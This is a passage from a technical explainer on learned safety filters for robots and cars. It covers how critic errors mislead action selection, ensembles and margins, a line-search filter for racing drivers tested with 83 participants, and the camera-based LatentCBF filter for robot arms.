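As the batch grew, the contrastive critics chose actions with higher scores and lower true values. With 256 candidates, the worst of them chose an action outside the disk 94% of the time. Its choices fell short of the best candidate by 0.98 on average, while random choices fell short by 0.57. The Bellman-trained critic fell short by only 0.08. This is encouraging for safety critics, which are usually trained with a Bellman equation. But Kim and colleagues' critic was also trained with one, so Bellman training doesn't guarantee that a critic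 will avoid this problem.

### How errors mislead each selection rule

The rule that picks the highest-scoring action searches the whole action space, so a large positive error anywhere in it can change the choice. In the steering example from the previous section, the best action is −0.7, which leaves 1 metre to spare. If the critic overrates every action by 0.2 metres, the rule still picks −0.7. But if the critic has a spurious peak at −0.15, where the true score is −0.7 metres, and the error there exceeds 1.7 metres, the rule steers the car into the obstacle. Oh and colleagues found that searching the full action space failed in their racing filter.

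The rule that takes the nearest acceptable action stops at the border of the acceptable set, where a small error can change whether an action counts as acceptable. With a proposal of 0, the correct answer is 0.2. If the critic overrates every action by 0.2 metres, the rule stops at 0.1, where the true score is −0.2. If it underrates every action by 0.2 metres, the rule steers further than necessary, to 0.3. When errors in both directions are equally likely, about half the actions chosen at the border are unsafe, though usually by a small amount. A spurious peak affects this rule only if it is closer to the proposal than the true border is. The peak at −0.15 is closer, and an error of just 0.7 metres would make it look acceptable.

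*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) gives evidence that small differences in score are unreliable. At each step, the program tried four candidate actions in a copy of the environment, and the critic chose among them by scoring the real next states, which is easier than scoring actions. The success rate was 54.4% with a single sampled action and 70.4% when the critic chose among four.

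The researchers also compared the critic's ranking with estimated chances of success for 195 pairs of candidates. The critic ordered 57% of the pairs correctly. It was right 53% of the time in the half of pairs with the smallest score differences and 71% in the quarter with the largest. It correctly ordered 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action had succeeded in all three trials and the other in none. A critic can therefore recognise clearly dangerous actions well and still be unreliable near the threshold.

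Resampling until an action passes is more cautious because it stops at the first acceptable draw, but it fails when safe proposals are rare. Suppose unsafe actions have a true score of −0.5, safe ones have a true score of +0.3, and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. The critic then accepts 0.6% of unsafe draws and 93% of safe ones. If 24% of the policy's draws are safe, only 2% of accepted actions are unsafe. That share rises to 11% if 5% of draws are safe, and to 87% if one in a thousand is. Accepted actions are therefore most likely to be unsafe when the task policy rarely proposes safe ones, which is when it most needs correcting.

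### Ensembles with a pessimistic vote

One defence is to train several critics and have the filter use the most pessimistic estimate. For worst-margin critics, this is the lowest score, so an action passes only if every critic accepts it. For failure-probability critics, it is the highest predicted risk.

This works well if the critics make different mistakes. In the batch of unsafe candidates, five critics with independent errors would all accept a given candidate about once in 100 billion cases. If half the variance of each critic's error is common to all five, the rate rises to about once in 32,000, and if their errors are identical, five critics are no better than one.

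The table compares using an ensemble of critics with raising the threshold for a single critic. The last column shows the downside of each, which is the chance of rejecting a safe action whose true score is +0.3.

| Test | False acceptance among 100 unsafe candidates | Among 2,000 | Safe action rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic, threshold 0 | 46% | almost certain | 7% |
| One critic, threshold 0.24 | 1% | 19% | 38% |
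| One critic, threshold 0.38 | 0.05% | 1% | 66% |
| Five critics, half the error variance shared | 0.3% | 6% | 21% |
| Five critics, independent errors | almost never | almost never | 29% |

Critics trained on the same data tend to share mistakes. Bakshi and Bose found that disagreement among five scorers understated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8. They tested a cautious score, the scorers' mean minus their standard deviation, in an aggressive planning search. On the drawer task with 500 synthetic labels, it raised the return from 504 to 801, but running the policy without a search returned 898. On the plate task it made no clear difference (436 before, 406 after). With human labels, the drawer opened in only one of ten runs. Kim and colleagues also used an ensemble critic that combined its scores pessimistically, but it did not prevent the collapse.

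*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) reports better results in a safety setting. Its filter limits a cost that builds up over an episode. Several critics predict the future cost of each candidate action, and the filter compares the highest prediction with the remaining budget. By default, the filter only makes actions predicted to exceed the budget less likely. A stricter version forbids them and, if every candidate exceeds the budget, takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. Compared with an earlier safe-learning method, the default filter earned a higher return in four of five benchmarks, with the same or a lower cost. In the fifth, both cost and return were lower. These results do not isolate the effect of using the highest prediction from the rest of the system.

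Pessimism is most useful if it affects which candidate the search picks. *CARE-VI* (2026) tested this by artificially raising its critics' scores for particular actions. Its method ranks candidates by the critics' mean score minus their disagreement, and a separate critic then evaluates the winner. Evaluating the winner with a different critic did not by itself improve the choices.

Some filters respond to disagreement in the opposite way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes one that finds the smallest correction satisfying a safety constraint but relaxes the constraint when its critics disagree. With one control, a constraint slope of 1 and a relaxation penalty of 1, a required correction of 0.4 shrinks to 0.4/(1 + σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the critics' scores. If σ is 1, the correction is halved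 to 0.2. This prevents large corrections based on uncertain scores, but it also allows larger constraint violations where the critics are least reliable.

### A safety margin on the threshold

The simplest defence is to raise the threshold, as Sue and colleagues did. As the table above shows, the right margin depends on the number of candidates. A margin that suits 100 candidates is too small for 2,000, and the margin needed for 2,000 rejects most of the moderately safe actions.

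In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) adjust the margin while the machine is running. After each step, their filter uses the next state to compute the Bellman target for the action just executed. It records how far the action's score exceeded this target and adds a high quantile of these past excesses to the threshold. The quantile rises if the excesses go over the predicted limit more often than a chosen rate α, and falls if they do so less often.

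They compared this with a fixed threshold in two driving simulations. The replacement action came from a safety actor or was the best-scoring of a few actions. In the simpler simulation, unsafe steps fell from 1.2 per run to zero, while steps under safety control rose from 10.2 to 22.3 out of about 600. In the harder simulation, the strictest setting, α = 0.1, cut unsafe steps from 140 to 20 out of 1,000 but also lowered the goals reached per run from 1.16 to 0.80. With α = 0.4, the car had 44 unsafe steps and reached 1.32 goals, so a better margin does not always slow the task. Without any filter, it reached 5.92 goals but had 287 unsafe steps.

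A step counts as unsafe in these results if its learned value is too low, so the figures do not directly measure collisions. The method also compares two learned values, and the difference between them can be small even if the network overrates both an action and the state it leads to. *When World Models Lie* (2026) makes this criticism of filters trained on a learned dynamics model. An optimistic model can predict harmless outcomes for unsafe actions, and the resulting safety score may be internally consistent but wrong.

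A wide search can also make the margin too small. The margin is based on errors for actions the machine has executed, but a wide search tends to pick the action with the largest error in a batch. In the constructed example, 99% of individual errors are below 0.47, but the largest of 2,000 errors averages 0.69. A filter that searches widely needs a margin based on the errors of the actions it selects.

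### Keeping to familiar actions

A filter can also keep the search out of regions where the critic is least reliable. Fujimoto and colleagues train a generative model to propose actions that are likely under the data, and the critic chooses only among these. They prioritize closeness to the data over other goals because a value estimate may be worthless without it. Conservative training instead teaches the critic to give unfamiliar actions lower scores.

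Drawing candidates from the robot's own policy does not always avoid the critic's mistakes. All of Kim and colleagues' candidates came from the policy, but some were rare actions that barely appeared in the critic's training data. The search therefore has to check whether the critic was trained on similar actions.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy built such a test into a safety filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025). They trained several networks to predict the next state and measured how much the predictions disagreed. When training the critic, they treated an outcome as a failure if the disagreement exceeded a limit. This method requires a learned dynamics model, but it shows that avoiding unfamiliar outcomes can also rule out safe actions.

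In their main simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack without dropping the top one.

| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Succeeded | Steps the filter changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% | 0% |
| Without the familiarity test | 30% | 1% | 68% | 7% |
| With the familiarity test | 20% | 8% | 72% | 38% |
| With a cruder measure of disagreement | 18% | 28% | 54% | 51% |

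The familiarity test prevented a third of the remaining failures, but the filter intervened five times as often. The cruder measure, which does not separate lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness, had the fewest failures, but it stopped the arm from finishing so often that fewer runs succeeded than with no filter.

The critic's errors also depend on the limit on disagreement. Seo and colleagues set this limit using data held out of training, and in a simulated car the resulting critic wrongly rejected 7% of safe states and accepted 5% of unsafe ones. With a stricter limit, it rejected 15% of the safe states, and with a looser one, it accepted 57% of the unsafe states.

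A search limited to familiar actions may also have little to choose from. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) shows that as a policy settles on one kind of behaviour, its candidates become so similar that the best is hardly better than a typical one. A safety filter may then have no emergency manoeuvre to choose. In the six-action racing example, excluding actions that the policy chooses less than 5% of the time would remove E, the safest action.

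More training data can cover those actions. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on trajectories that their planner had chosen, so the labels covered the actions an earlier scorer had overrated. The return on the drawer task rose from 504 to 834. Training a safety critic this way means trying actions that the critic may have wrongly accepted as safe, which is best done in a simulator.

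## Searching along one line: a safety filter for racing drivers

When a person is in control, a replacement action should be safe and close to what the person was trying to do. Oh and colleagues designed their human-centered safety filter for this situation. It searches only the straight line between the driver's action and the one a safety actor recommends, looking for the acceptable action nearest to the driver's.

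The filter runs in the racing simulator Assetto Corsa. Its networks receive the state as 133 numbers, and each action has three: steering, throttle and brake. The critic and the safety actor took three weeks to train. If one copy of the simulator ran in real time throughout, that would be about 54 million control steps at the filter's 30 steps per second.

### A limit on how fast safety may fall

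A worst-margin filter with a threshold of zero lets a driver use up the entire remaining margin in one step. It then has to correct sharply at the border. Oh and colleagues use a threshold that depends on the state:

Q(s, a) ≥ γ · V(s)

In this constraint, γ is a filter setting between 0 and 1, separate from the training discount factor that is also written γ. V(s) is the score of the safest available action. The undiscounted Bellman equation defines Q(s, a) as the smaller of the present margin and the next state's value V(s′), so every action that passes the filter leads to a state with V(s′) ≥ γ · V(s). With γ = 0.7, V(s) can fall by at most 30% per step.

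In control engineering, a *control barrier function* (CBF) is a function that stays non-negative in safe states, and the controller limits its decrease in this way. Checking the limit normally requires a dynamics model, but Oh and colleagues use the Q-function instead and call their version a Q-CBF.

As long as V(s) is non-negative, at least one action always satisfies the constraint:

1. The highest-scoring action a* has the score Q(s, a*) = V(s), by the definition of V.
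2. Since V(s) ≥ 0 and γ ≤ 1, V(s) ≥ γ · V(s).
3. Therefore Q(s, a*) ≥ γ · V(s), and a* passes.

The next state's value is then at least γ · V(s), which is also non-negative, so the argument repeats at every later step. The argument fails if V(s) is negative. With V(s) = −1 and γ = 0.7, the threshold is −0.7, but no action scores above −1, so none meets it. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to systems with disturbances and applies the constraint only where V(s) is non-negative, because no controller can guarantee safety elsewhere.

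The proof assumes exact values, but in practice the filter estimates V(s) by scoring the safety actor's action, as Chuang and colleagues do in their version for a robot hand. If that score is non-negative, the action passes even if it isn't the safest one available, so a search that includes it always finds an acceptable action. But a weak actor makes the filter more permissive. If the safest action scores 2 metres but the actor's scores only 1.2, the threshold for γ = 0.7 drops from 1.4 metres to 0.84.

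The moving threshold also reduces the effect of errors that all actions share. Suppose the critic overrates every action in a state by 50 centimetres. A filter with a fixed threshold of zero then accepts actions with true scores as low as −50 centimetres. But V(s) also rises by 50 centimetres, which raises the moving threshold by 35, so a filter that uses it is too lenient by only 15. This helps least near the border of the recoverable states, where γ · V(s) is close to zero. The moving threshold does not reduce the effect of an error in a single action's score.

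### One control step with γ = 0.7

Suppose a driver enters a bend too fast, steering at 0.2 with the throttle at 0.6 and no brake. The safety actor outputs steering at 0.7, no throttle and braking at 0.8. The critic scores this action at 2 metres, so V(s) = 2 and the threshold is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 metres. For simplicity, assume the score rises evenly along the line from the driver's action to the actor's.

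| Position on the line | Steering | Throttle | Brake | Score (metres) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (driver) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.8 | no |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1.1 | no |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.4 | yes |
| 75% | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 1.7 | yes |
| 100% (safety actor) | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 2.0 | yes |

The filter executes the action at 50%. A filter with a threshold of zero would have allowed the driver's action, because the car could still recover from it. It would then have intervened later, with less room to spare.

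If the scores are exact, the next state has a value of at least 1.4 metres. If that value is exactly 1.4 metres, the next threshold is 0.98 metres. The filter therefore makes a series of corrections when a driver keeps heading for the edge, starting while the car still has room. It makes none if the driver is already braking hard enough, even close to the edge.

### Scoring 2,000 candidates on the line

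Every point on the line has the form

a = (1 − λ) · a_driver + λ · a_safe

where λ runs from 0 to 1. At each control step, the filter generates 2,000 such candidates and scores them in one batch. It keeps those that satisfy the constraint and executes the one nearest to the driver's action, which is the one with the smallest λ.

A bisection search, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains the answer, would locate a threshold crossing as precisely as the scan, with about 11 evaluations instead of 2,000. But it would be certain to find the nearest acceptable action only if the score crossed the threshold once. A learned score may rise above the threshold, dip below it and rise again, and a dense scan finds the first acceptable stretch unless that stretch is extremely narrow. The scan also takes little computation. With a critic as small as SQRL's, scoring all 2,000 candidates would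 take about 200 million multiplications, which a processor can do in parallel, while bisection steps must run one after another.

Searching along one line also spaces the candidates finely, with neighbours differing by about 0.05% of the full correction. If the same 2,000 candidates were spread evenly over all three controls, each control would have only 12 or 13 levels, and its value could jump between levels from one control step to the next.

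### Why searching all three controls was less safe

Oh and colleagues also tried sampling candidates from the whole three-dimensional control space, but safety was unsatisfactory. Coarse sampling doesn't explain this well, because if the critic were accurate, a coarse search would still find a safe action, though one further from the driver's than necessary.

Errors in the critic are a more likely explanation, since a wider search is more likely to find an action that the critic overrates. Taking the nearest acceptable action makes this worse in three dimensions, because candidates close to the driver's action lie in every direction from it and their errors are largely independent. Neighbouring candidates on a line share most of their errors.

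The batch of unsafe actions from the previous section allows a rough comparison of searching the line with searching the whole space. Each unsafe candidate there had a 0.6% chance of being falsely accepted, and errors were similar over a distance of 0.1. Suppose that every action within 0.5 of the driver's is unsafe. In the bend example, the line has about 900 candidates within this distance but only about five independent errors, so the chance of a false acceptance is about 3%. A search of the whole space with 2,000 evenly spread candidates has about 260 within the same distance, each with a nearly independent error. (The driver is not braking, so half of the surrounding sphere lies outside the permitted range.) The chance of a false acceptance is then about 80%, and the filter would choose the falsely accepted action over any safe one because it is closer to the driver's.

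The critic's training is probably another reason to search only along the line. A critic trained together with a safety actor trains on many actions similar to the actor's, so its scores should be most reliable near the actor's end of the line. A search of the whole action space includes combinations that neither a driver nor the actor would normally choose, such as full throttle with full brake and the wheel turned away from the bend, and these are rare in the critic's training data.

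The Q-function has less support from training data near the driver's end of the line, because human drivers choose actions that the safety actor would not. The filter selects an action as close to that end as it can. Searching only along a line exposes the filter to fewer of the Q-function's errors, but a spurious peak near the driver's action can still lead it to select an unsafe action.

### Safe actions that the line misses

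Moving along the line changes all three controls in fixed proportions. In the example above, halving the throttle to 0.3 without changing the steering or brake might also have raised the score to 1.4 metres. That action is 0.3 away from the driver's, while the midpoint of the line is 0.56 away. The filter can't choose the closer action because every candidate that reduces the throttle also adds steering and braking.

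Searching along the line can also steer a driver around the wrong side of an obstacle. The car in the earlier steering example passes the obstacle with 1 metre to spare if it steers left at −0.7 and 40 centimetres if it steers right at 0.4. The driver proposes 0, and the safety actor recommends −0.7. With γ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.2 metres, so the nearest acceptable action is 0.3, to the right. The line contains only actions to the left, so the filter chooses −0.54. With γ = 0.7, no action to the right is acceptable, and the filter's choice, −0.64, is the nearest acceptable action overall. Restricting the search to the line therefore causes more unnecessary correction at low settings of γ, because more of the actions off the line are acceptable.

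If the safety actor is stuck on a lower peak, the line leads to that peak and misses the higher one. The filter still has an acceptable action as long as the lower peak scores zero or more.

Other searches can try actions off the line. Tabbara and colleagues add random variations to the proposed action, which can change one control more than another. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots to compete against each other, enforces the same kind of constraint by using a fixed number of gradient steps to search for a safe action close to the proposed one. If this search fails, the filter executes the safety actor's action. Gradient steps can correct a single control, but they can also stop at a local maximum.

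### Testing the filter with 83 drivers

Oh and colleagues tested the filter in person with 83 participants of varied driving skill. Each participant drove three sessions, the first and third without assistance. For the second, they were assigned to drive unassisted, with the human-centered filter, or with a last-resort filter, which hands control to the safety actor when it classifies the current state as unsafe. When the human-centered filter intervened, the display showed the driver how much it was changing each control.

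The researchers counted off-track incidents and collisions per minute. They also measured *input modification*, the size of the difference between the driver's action and the executed one. This measure covered all control steps, including those without an intervention. They measured smoothness by the squared change in the controls from one step to the next and by the car's *jerk*, the rate at which its acceleration changes. The drivers also rated their experience. The table shows how the human-centered filter compared in the second session, where "significant" means a p-value below 0.05.

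| Measure | Compared with no assistance | Compared with the last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Off-track incidents and collisions | significantly safer | fewer of both, not significant |
| Input modification | does not apply | large corrections less frequent |
| Change in controls, and jerk | no significant difference | significantly lower |
| Rated confidence in safety | significantly higher | higher, not significant |
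| Rated sense of control | lower, not significant | significantly higher |
| Rated smoothness | lower, not significant | significantly higher |
| Rated satisfaction | significantly higher | significantly higher |

Participants who drove with the human-centered filter all had close to zero failures. This is strong evidence that the filter makes driving safer than no assistance, at least in this simulator. The study found no significant difference in safety between this filter and the last-resort filter, so its advantage over the last-resort filter is in how the assistance feels.

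Oh and colleagues conclude that the filter improves safety without compromising the driver's sense of control or comfort. The claim about control and comfort is less certain because it relies on differences that were not statistically significant. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 28 drivers. A standard comparison of two groups that size has less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference smaller than three quarters of a standard deviation. Average ratings for control and smoothness were highest without assistance, so a moderate loss of either remains possible.

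The human-centered filter intervenes earlier than the other filter, because it limits the fall in safety, and it stays near the driver's action when it intervenes. Oh and colleagues suspect that both features make it smoother, but the trial with 83 drivers did not test them separately. It also did not test a filter that searches the whole control space, so the case for searching along one line depends only on the researchers' experience during development.

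A simulator also makes the filter's task easier. The critic learned from the same physics the participants drove in, and the filter could read the state directly from the program. On a real track, worn tyres or a wet surface could change an action's effect, and sensors would add errors to the 133 inputs. Drivers in a simulator also know that a crash can't hurt them, which may affect how they drive and how willingly they accept a correction.

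### How strict to make the limit

Oh and colleagues tested settings of γ from 0 to 0.9. At γ = 0, the constraint is the ordinary test that an action scores at least zero. As γ approaches 1, the filter allows almost no fall in safety, so the set of acceptable actions shrinks towards the highest-scoring one. The table applies five settings to the driver in the bend, for whom V(s) is 2 metres. The last column gives the lowest value the constraint would allow after three control steps, or a tenth of a second.

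| γ | Threshold (metres) | Correction, as a share of the line | Lowest value after three steps (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | none | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 17% | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 83% | 1.46 |

The right value of γ also depends on how often the filter acts. At 30 steps per second, a γ of 0.7 lets the safety value halve in about 0.065 seconds. To allow the same rate of decline at 60 steps per second, γ must be the square root of 0.7, or about 0.84.

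Chuang and colleagues measured the effect of γ on their simulated robot hand, which acts 20 times a second. They combined the line search with a critic that predicts a distribution of safety values, and scored each action by the average of the worst 30% of that distribution. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 reduced the share of goals on which the hand dropped the rubber duck from 6.6% to 4.8%. It also reduced the share of goals reached from 87.4% to 82.0% and raised the average correction from 10.8% to 17.2% of the control range limit. At 0.95, the line search changed the actions slightly more than a filter that switched to the safety actor (16.5% on average), but the hand still dropped the duck less often and reached more goals with the line search.

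A different filter, which uses a network to add a small correction to every action without any search, did better on both measures. With it, the hand reached 91.3% of its goals, with drops on 4.5%. Chuang and colleagues observed that an object could slip from an apparently stable grasp after a barely visible change in finger motion. A filter that acts only when the critic flags an action as dangerous has trouble preventing such failures, however well it searches.

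### The constraint on other machines

The limit on the fall in safety doesn't require a line search, and later work has used it on other machines, including a camera-guided robot arm in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* tests it on a simulated four-legged robot with 12 controls. While the robot walked, a second network, trained to make the robot fall, pushed its body with a force of up to 50 newtons. The next push is unknown, so the filter uses this network to choose the worst push against each candidate action, then applies the limit to the resulting score.

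The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with this filter, in 38% of trials with a filter that switched to the safety actor, and in 16% with no filter. (Fifty trials without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.) The switching filter waited until the last moment to intervene, when a small error in the critic was enough to cause a fall. It also alternated so rapidly between the two controllers that the robot made little progress.

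The constraint protects only the safety margin, not the machine's ability to finish its task. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,000 simulated races with small model cars. A filter that applied the constraint to an ordinary worst-margin critic completed 98.2% of races without a collision, but it made only one successful overtake per race and otherwise stayed stuck behind slower cars.

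The researchers then trained two critics, one for getting safely ahead of an opponent and one for staying there, and limited how far the value from whichever critic applied could fall. The safe rate was almost the same, at 98.0%, while overtakes rose to 9.6 per race and the average time for two laps fell from 111 seconds to 97. The nearest acceptable action therefore depends on what the critic was trained to measure. If it measures only distance from danger, the filter will let a car follow a slow opponent indefinitely.

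## Thousands of candidates for a robot arm: camera-based safety filters

The racing filter gets the car's exact state from the simulator. A robot arm that handles everyday objects usually has only camera images, and no sensor measures how close an open bag of sweets is to spilling. A camera-based filter must learn from images what a failure looks like and which actions lead to one. The search is also harder, because the arms in this section usually have seven controls, compared with the car's three.

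*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter of this kind that switches control to a safety actor whenever the critic rejects a proposed action. That filter's successor, LatentCBF, searches for the nearest acceptable action instead. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, first posted in November 2025, presents LatentCBF and explains why a critic trained in the earlier way works poorly for this search.

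### Scoring actions from images

An *encoder* is a network that condenses an image into a shorter list of numbers, the *encoding*. LatentCBF's robot arm has one camera on its wrist and another that views the scene from outside. A ready-made image network called DINOv3 encodes both pictures. The program averages each encoding over its picture, adds data on the arm's position and movements, and passes the resulting 786 numbers to the critic.

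A *world model* is a network that predicts the next encoding from the current one and an action. The researchers trained one on 735 recorded trajectories, then trained the critic and the safety actor inside it, so no real bag spilled during that stage. At run time, the filter encodes the current images as z and scores each candidate action a directly as Q(z, a), so it doesn't need the world model to compare candidates.

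The worst-margin Bellman equation also needs a margin g(z). For a car, this is a distance in metres. For the bag, people label recorded images as spilled or not spilled, which is much easier than judging how close each image is to a spill. A network then learns the margin from these labels.

### Why a yes-or-no classifier gives a flat score

The earlier training method pushes the margin of safe images above a fixed positive value and the margin of failed images below the matching negative value. It does not reward the network for telling a nearly spilled bag from one lying flat on the table. The margin must also be bounded, here between −1 and 1, for the Bellman equation to have a single solution. As a result, almost every safe image scores near the maximum and almost every failed image near the minimum, with an abrupt change in between.

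The critic takes on this shape. Suppose a bag spills when it tilts more than 40 degrees. It is now tilted 20 degrees, and the arm can always hold it still after the next action. The table compares a classifier margin with a smooth margin that falls evenly from 1 when the bag is level to 0 at 40 degrees.

| Change in tilt | Tilt afterwards | Score with a classifier margin | Score with a smooth margin |
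|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20° | 1 | 0.50 |
| +3° | 23° | 1 | 0.425 |
| +6° | 26° | 1 | 0.35 |
| +12° | 32° | 1 | 0.20 |
| +18° | 38° | 1 | 0.05 |
| +24° | 44° | −1 | −0.10 |

Like the racing filter, LatentCBF accepts an action if it scores at least a set fraction of the best available score. With a fraction of 0.85, the threshold is 0.85 for the classifier margin and 0.425 for the smooth margin. The classifier filter accepts a change of 18 degrees, which leaves 2 degrees to spare, while the smooth filter stops at 3 degrees.

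The first five actions tie under the classifier, so a search can't rank them. In a real network, their order would depend on small errors. The fraction also makes no difference, because every action scores 1 or −1.

The researchers demonstrated the effect on a simulated car, computing the critic on a grid to exclude learning errors. All the sampled steering actions scored similarly high with a classifier margin, but about half scored lower than the rest with a smooth margin.

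### Smoothing the margin with a gradient penalty

The remedy comes from research on generating images. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) proposed a *gradient penalty*, an extra training term that keeps a network's slope close to a chosen value. LatentCBF trains its margin by minimising

w₁ · ( average g over failed images − average g over safe images ) + w₂ · average ( ‖∇g‖ − β )²

The first term pushes safe and failed images apart. In the second, ‖∇g‖ is the steepness of the margin, and the average is over random points on straight lines between a safe encoding and a failed one. The penalty keeps the steepness near β along these lines, so the margin falls gradually. On the real robot, β was 0.02, so the margin falls from +0.5 to −0.5 over a distance of about 50 in the space of encodings.

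Adding a constant to g would change neither term, so these two terms alone cannot train the network to identify where failure begins. A third term penalises g for having the wrong sign, which places zero at the border between safe and failed images. The method uses the same yes-or-no labels as before. Its margin is a distance between encodings and has no physical unit, so two bags with equal margins may not be equally close to spilling.

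In the car simulation, the penalty reduced the largest change in the margin within one control step from 1.2 to 0.17 on average. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, but the share of states that the network wrongly classified as safe, which is the dangerous error, rose from 0.63% to 1.0%. The share it wrongly classified as failed dropped from 2.5% to 0.6%.

A smooth margin also limits how steep the critic's state value can be. Let L_g be the greatest steepness of the margin, L_V that of the value, and L_f the most by which one control step can multiply the distance between two states. With a training discount of γ, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* proves that

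L_V ≤ L_g · max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) }

Two nearby states can have different values because their present margins differ, by at most L_g times the distance between the states. Their values can also differ because the states lead to different next states, which are at most L_f times as far apart. The second case gives L_V ≤ (1 − γ)L_g + γL_f·L_V, and solving for L_V gives the other part of the bound.

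The proof requires γL_f to be less than 1. With the hardware discount of 0.995, this means one step can increase the distance between two states by no more than 0.5%. Contact between a gripper and an object can easily exceed that, and the researchers acknowledge that a learned encoding isn't guaranteed to meet the condition. The theorem also proves only that a smooth margin keeps the value smooth, and the evidence that a steep margin makes the value steep comes from the car results.

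In *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, a separate group (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026) found the same weakness in motion planning. They planned movements for a simulated seven-joint arm, without cameras, by following slopes in a learned encoding of its joint positions. They found that the planner gets trapped because a collision classifier has almost no slope far from an obstacle and a very steep one close to it. They replaced the classifier with a smoother safety score and corrected each unsafe step by moving along the score's slope. The arm then reached its target without a collision in 75.6% of trials with a fixed obstacle, 12 percentage points more than with the best of 35 classifier settings. They also trained the score on the planner's own movements, so smoothness may not explain the whole gain.

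### Training the critic on the task policy's actions

A smooth margin is of little use if the critic wasn't trained on the actions it must evaluate. In the earlier method, the critic learns only from the safety actor's trajectories. A safety actor trained to avoid spills may never grasp the bag, so the critic gets no examples of dragging or lifting it.

In LatentCBF, half of the critic's training data comes from the task policy's behaviour. Each training episode starts from the encoding of a randomly chosen recorded image and runs for only eight steps inside the world model, because longer predictions become unreliable. Either the task policy or the safety actor, chosen at random with equal probability, controls the whole episode.

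This changes what the critic measures, because the training target uses the next action of whichever policy controls the episode. In the safety actor's episodes, that approximates the best later behaviour, as the worst-margin equation requires. In the other half, the target reflects what happens if the task policy stays in control, which is at most as safe as the best behaviour. The critic therefore probably gives too low a value to some actions from which the arm could still recover, so the filter may intervene earlier than it needs to. The critic also becomes specific to one task policy, whereas Sue and colleagues could use their filter with controllers it had not trained with.

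A corrected robot visits states that neither policy reaches alone, so some states are still missing from the training data after the task policy's data is added. Ravula and Ramesh trained their safety score on the movements of a planner that ignored obstacles. When they placed the obstacles at random, success dropped to 33.0%, which they attribute to the difference between the training movements and the corrected ones.

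### Why uniform sampling fails in seven dimensions

Each action for the LatentCBF arm consists of three numbers for the gripper's movement, three for its rotation and one that opens or closes it. If the filter drew candidates evenly from this space and half of each number's range were independently acceptable, only 1 draw in 128 would pass, as in the earlier example of a seven-joint arm. The table shows how quickly this share falls.

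| Acceptable share of each control's range | Draws per acceptable action: 3 controls | 7 controls | 29 controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 8 | 128 | 537 million |
| 1/3 | 27 | 2,187 | 7 × 10¹³ |
| 1/5 | 125 | 78,125 | 2 × 10²⁰ |

The last column corresponds to the humanoid robot for which Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, trained a network to replace the search.

In practice the controls are rarely all critical at once. If only the upward movement of a bag is dangerous, half of all uniform draws may be acceptable, but almost all of them are far from the proposal. Suppose every control ranges from −1 to 1, the task policy proposes 0 for each, and lowering the vertical movement to −0.1 would make the action acceptable. The nearest acceptable action is then 0.1 away, but the nearest one among 7,600 uniform draws is typically about 0.5 away, because a draw close to the proposal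 in one control is almost certainly far from it in at least one of the other six. Halving that distance would take about two million draws.

### 7,600 candidates on 19 lines

LatentCBF concentrates its candidates where a useful correction is likely to be. It places 400 evenly spaced candidates on each of 19 straight lines through the action space:

| What varies along the line | Other controls stay at | Lines |
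|---|---|---|
| From the task action to the safety actor's action: movement and rotation together, movement only, rotation only, or one direction of movement | the task action | 6 |
| From the task action to zero: movement and rotation together, or one direction of movement | the task action | 4 |
| From the safety actor's action to the task action: one direction of movement | the safety actor's action | 3 |
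| From the safety actor's action to zero: one direction of movement | the safety actor's action | 3 |
| Across the usual range in the data: one direction of movement | the task action | 3 |

The first line in the table is almost the same as the racing filter's only line. The other lines let the filter change one part of an action and leave the rest alone. If the arm is about to lift the bag diagonally by the wrong end, the filter can cancel the upward movement and keep the sideways one.

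In the example above, a line that lowers only the vertical movement would find the correction to within a few thousandths. An even grid with the same total number of candidates would have fewer than four levels for each of the seven controls. The number of lines grows only in proportion to the number of controls. But the lines would miss a safe action that requires, say, a combination of sideways movement and rotation that neither policy proposed.

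Searching more lines also raises the chance of finding an action that the critic overrates. With the error rates assumed earlier for unsafe candidates, the chance of at least one false acceptance on a line of length 1 is about 6%. For 19 such lines it could be as high as 69%, though it would actually be lower because several lines start from the same point and share errors there. LatentCBF subtracts a small constant from its scores to allow for such mistakes. If no candidate passes, it executes the safety actor's action.

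### What the search costs per control step

The researchers timed two ways of scoring candidates on a GPU with 48 GB of memory. One passes each candidate through the world model and scores the predicted next encoding, while the other scores the candidate directly.

| Candidates | Through the world model | Scored directly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.7 ms | 0.33 ms |
| 30 | 114.6 ms | 0.32 ms |
| 50 | out of memory | 1.85 ms |
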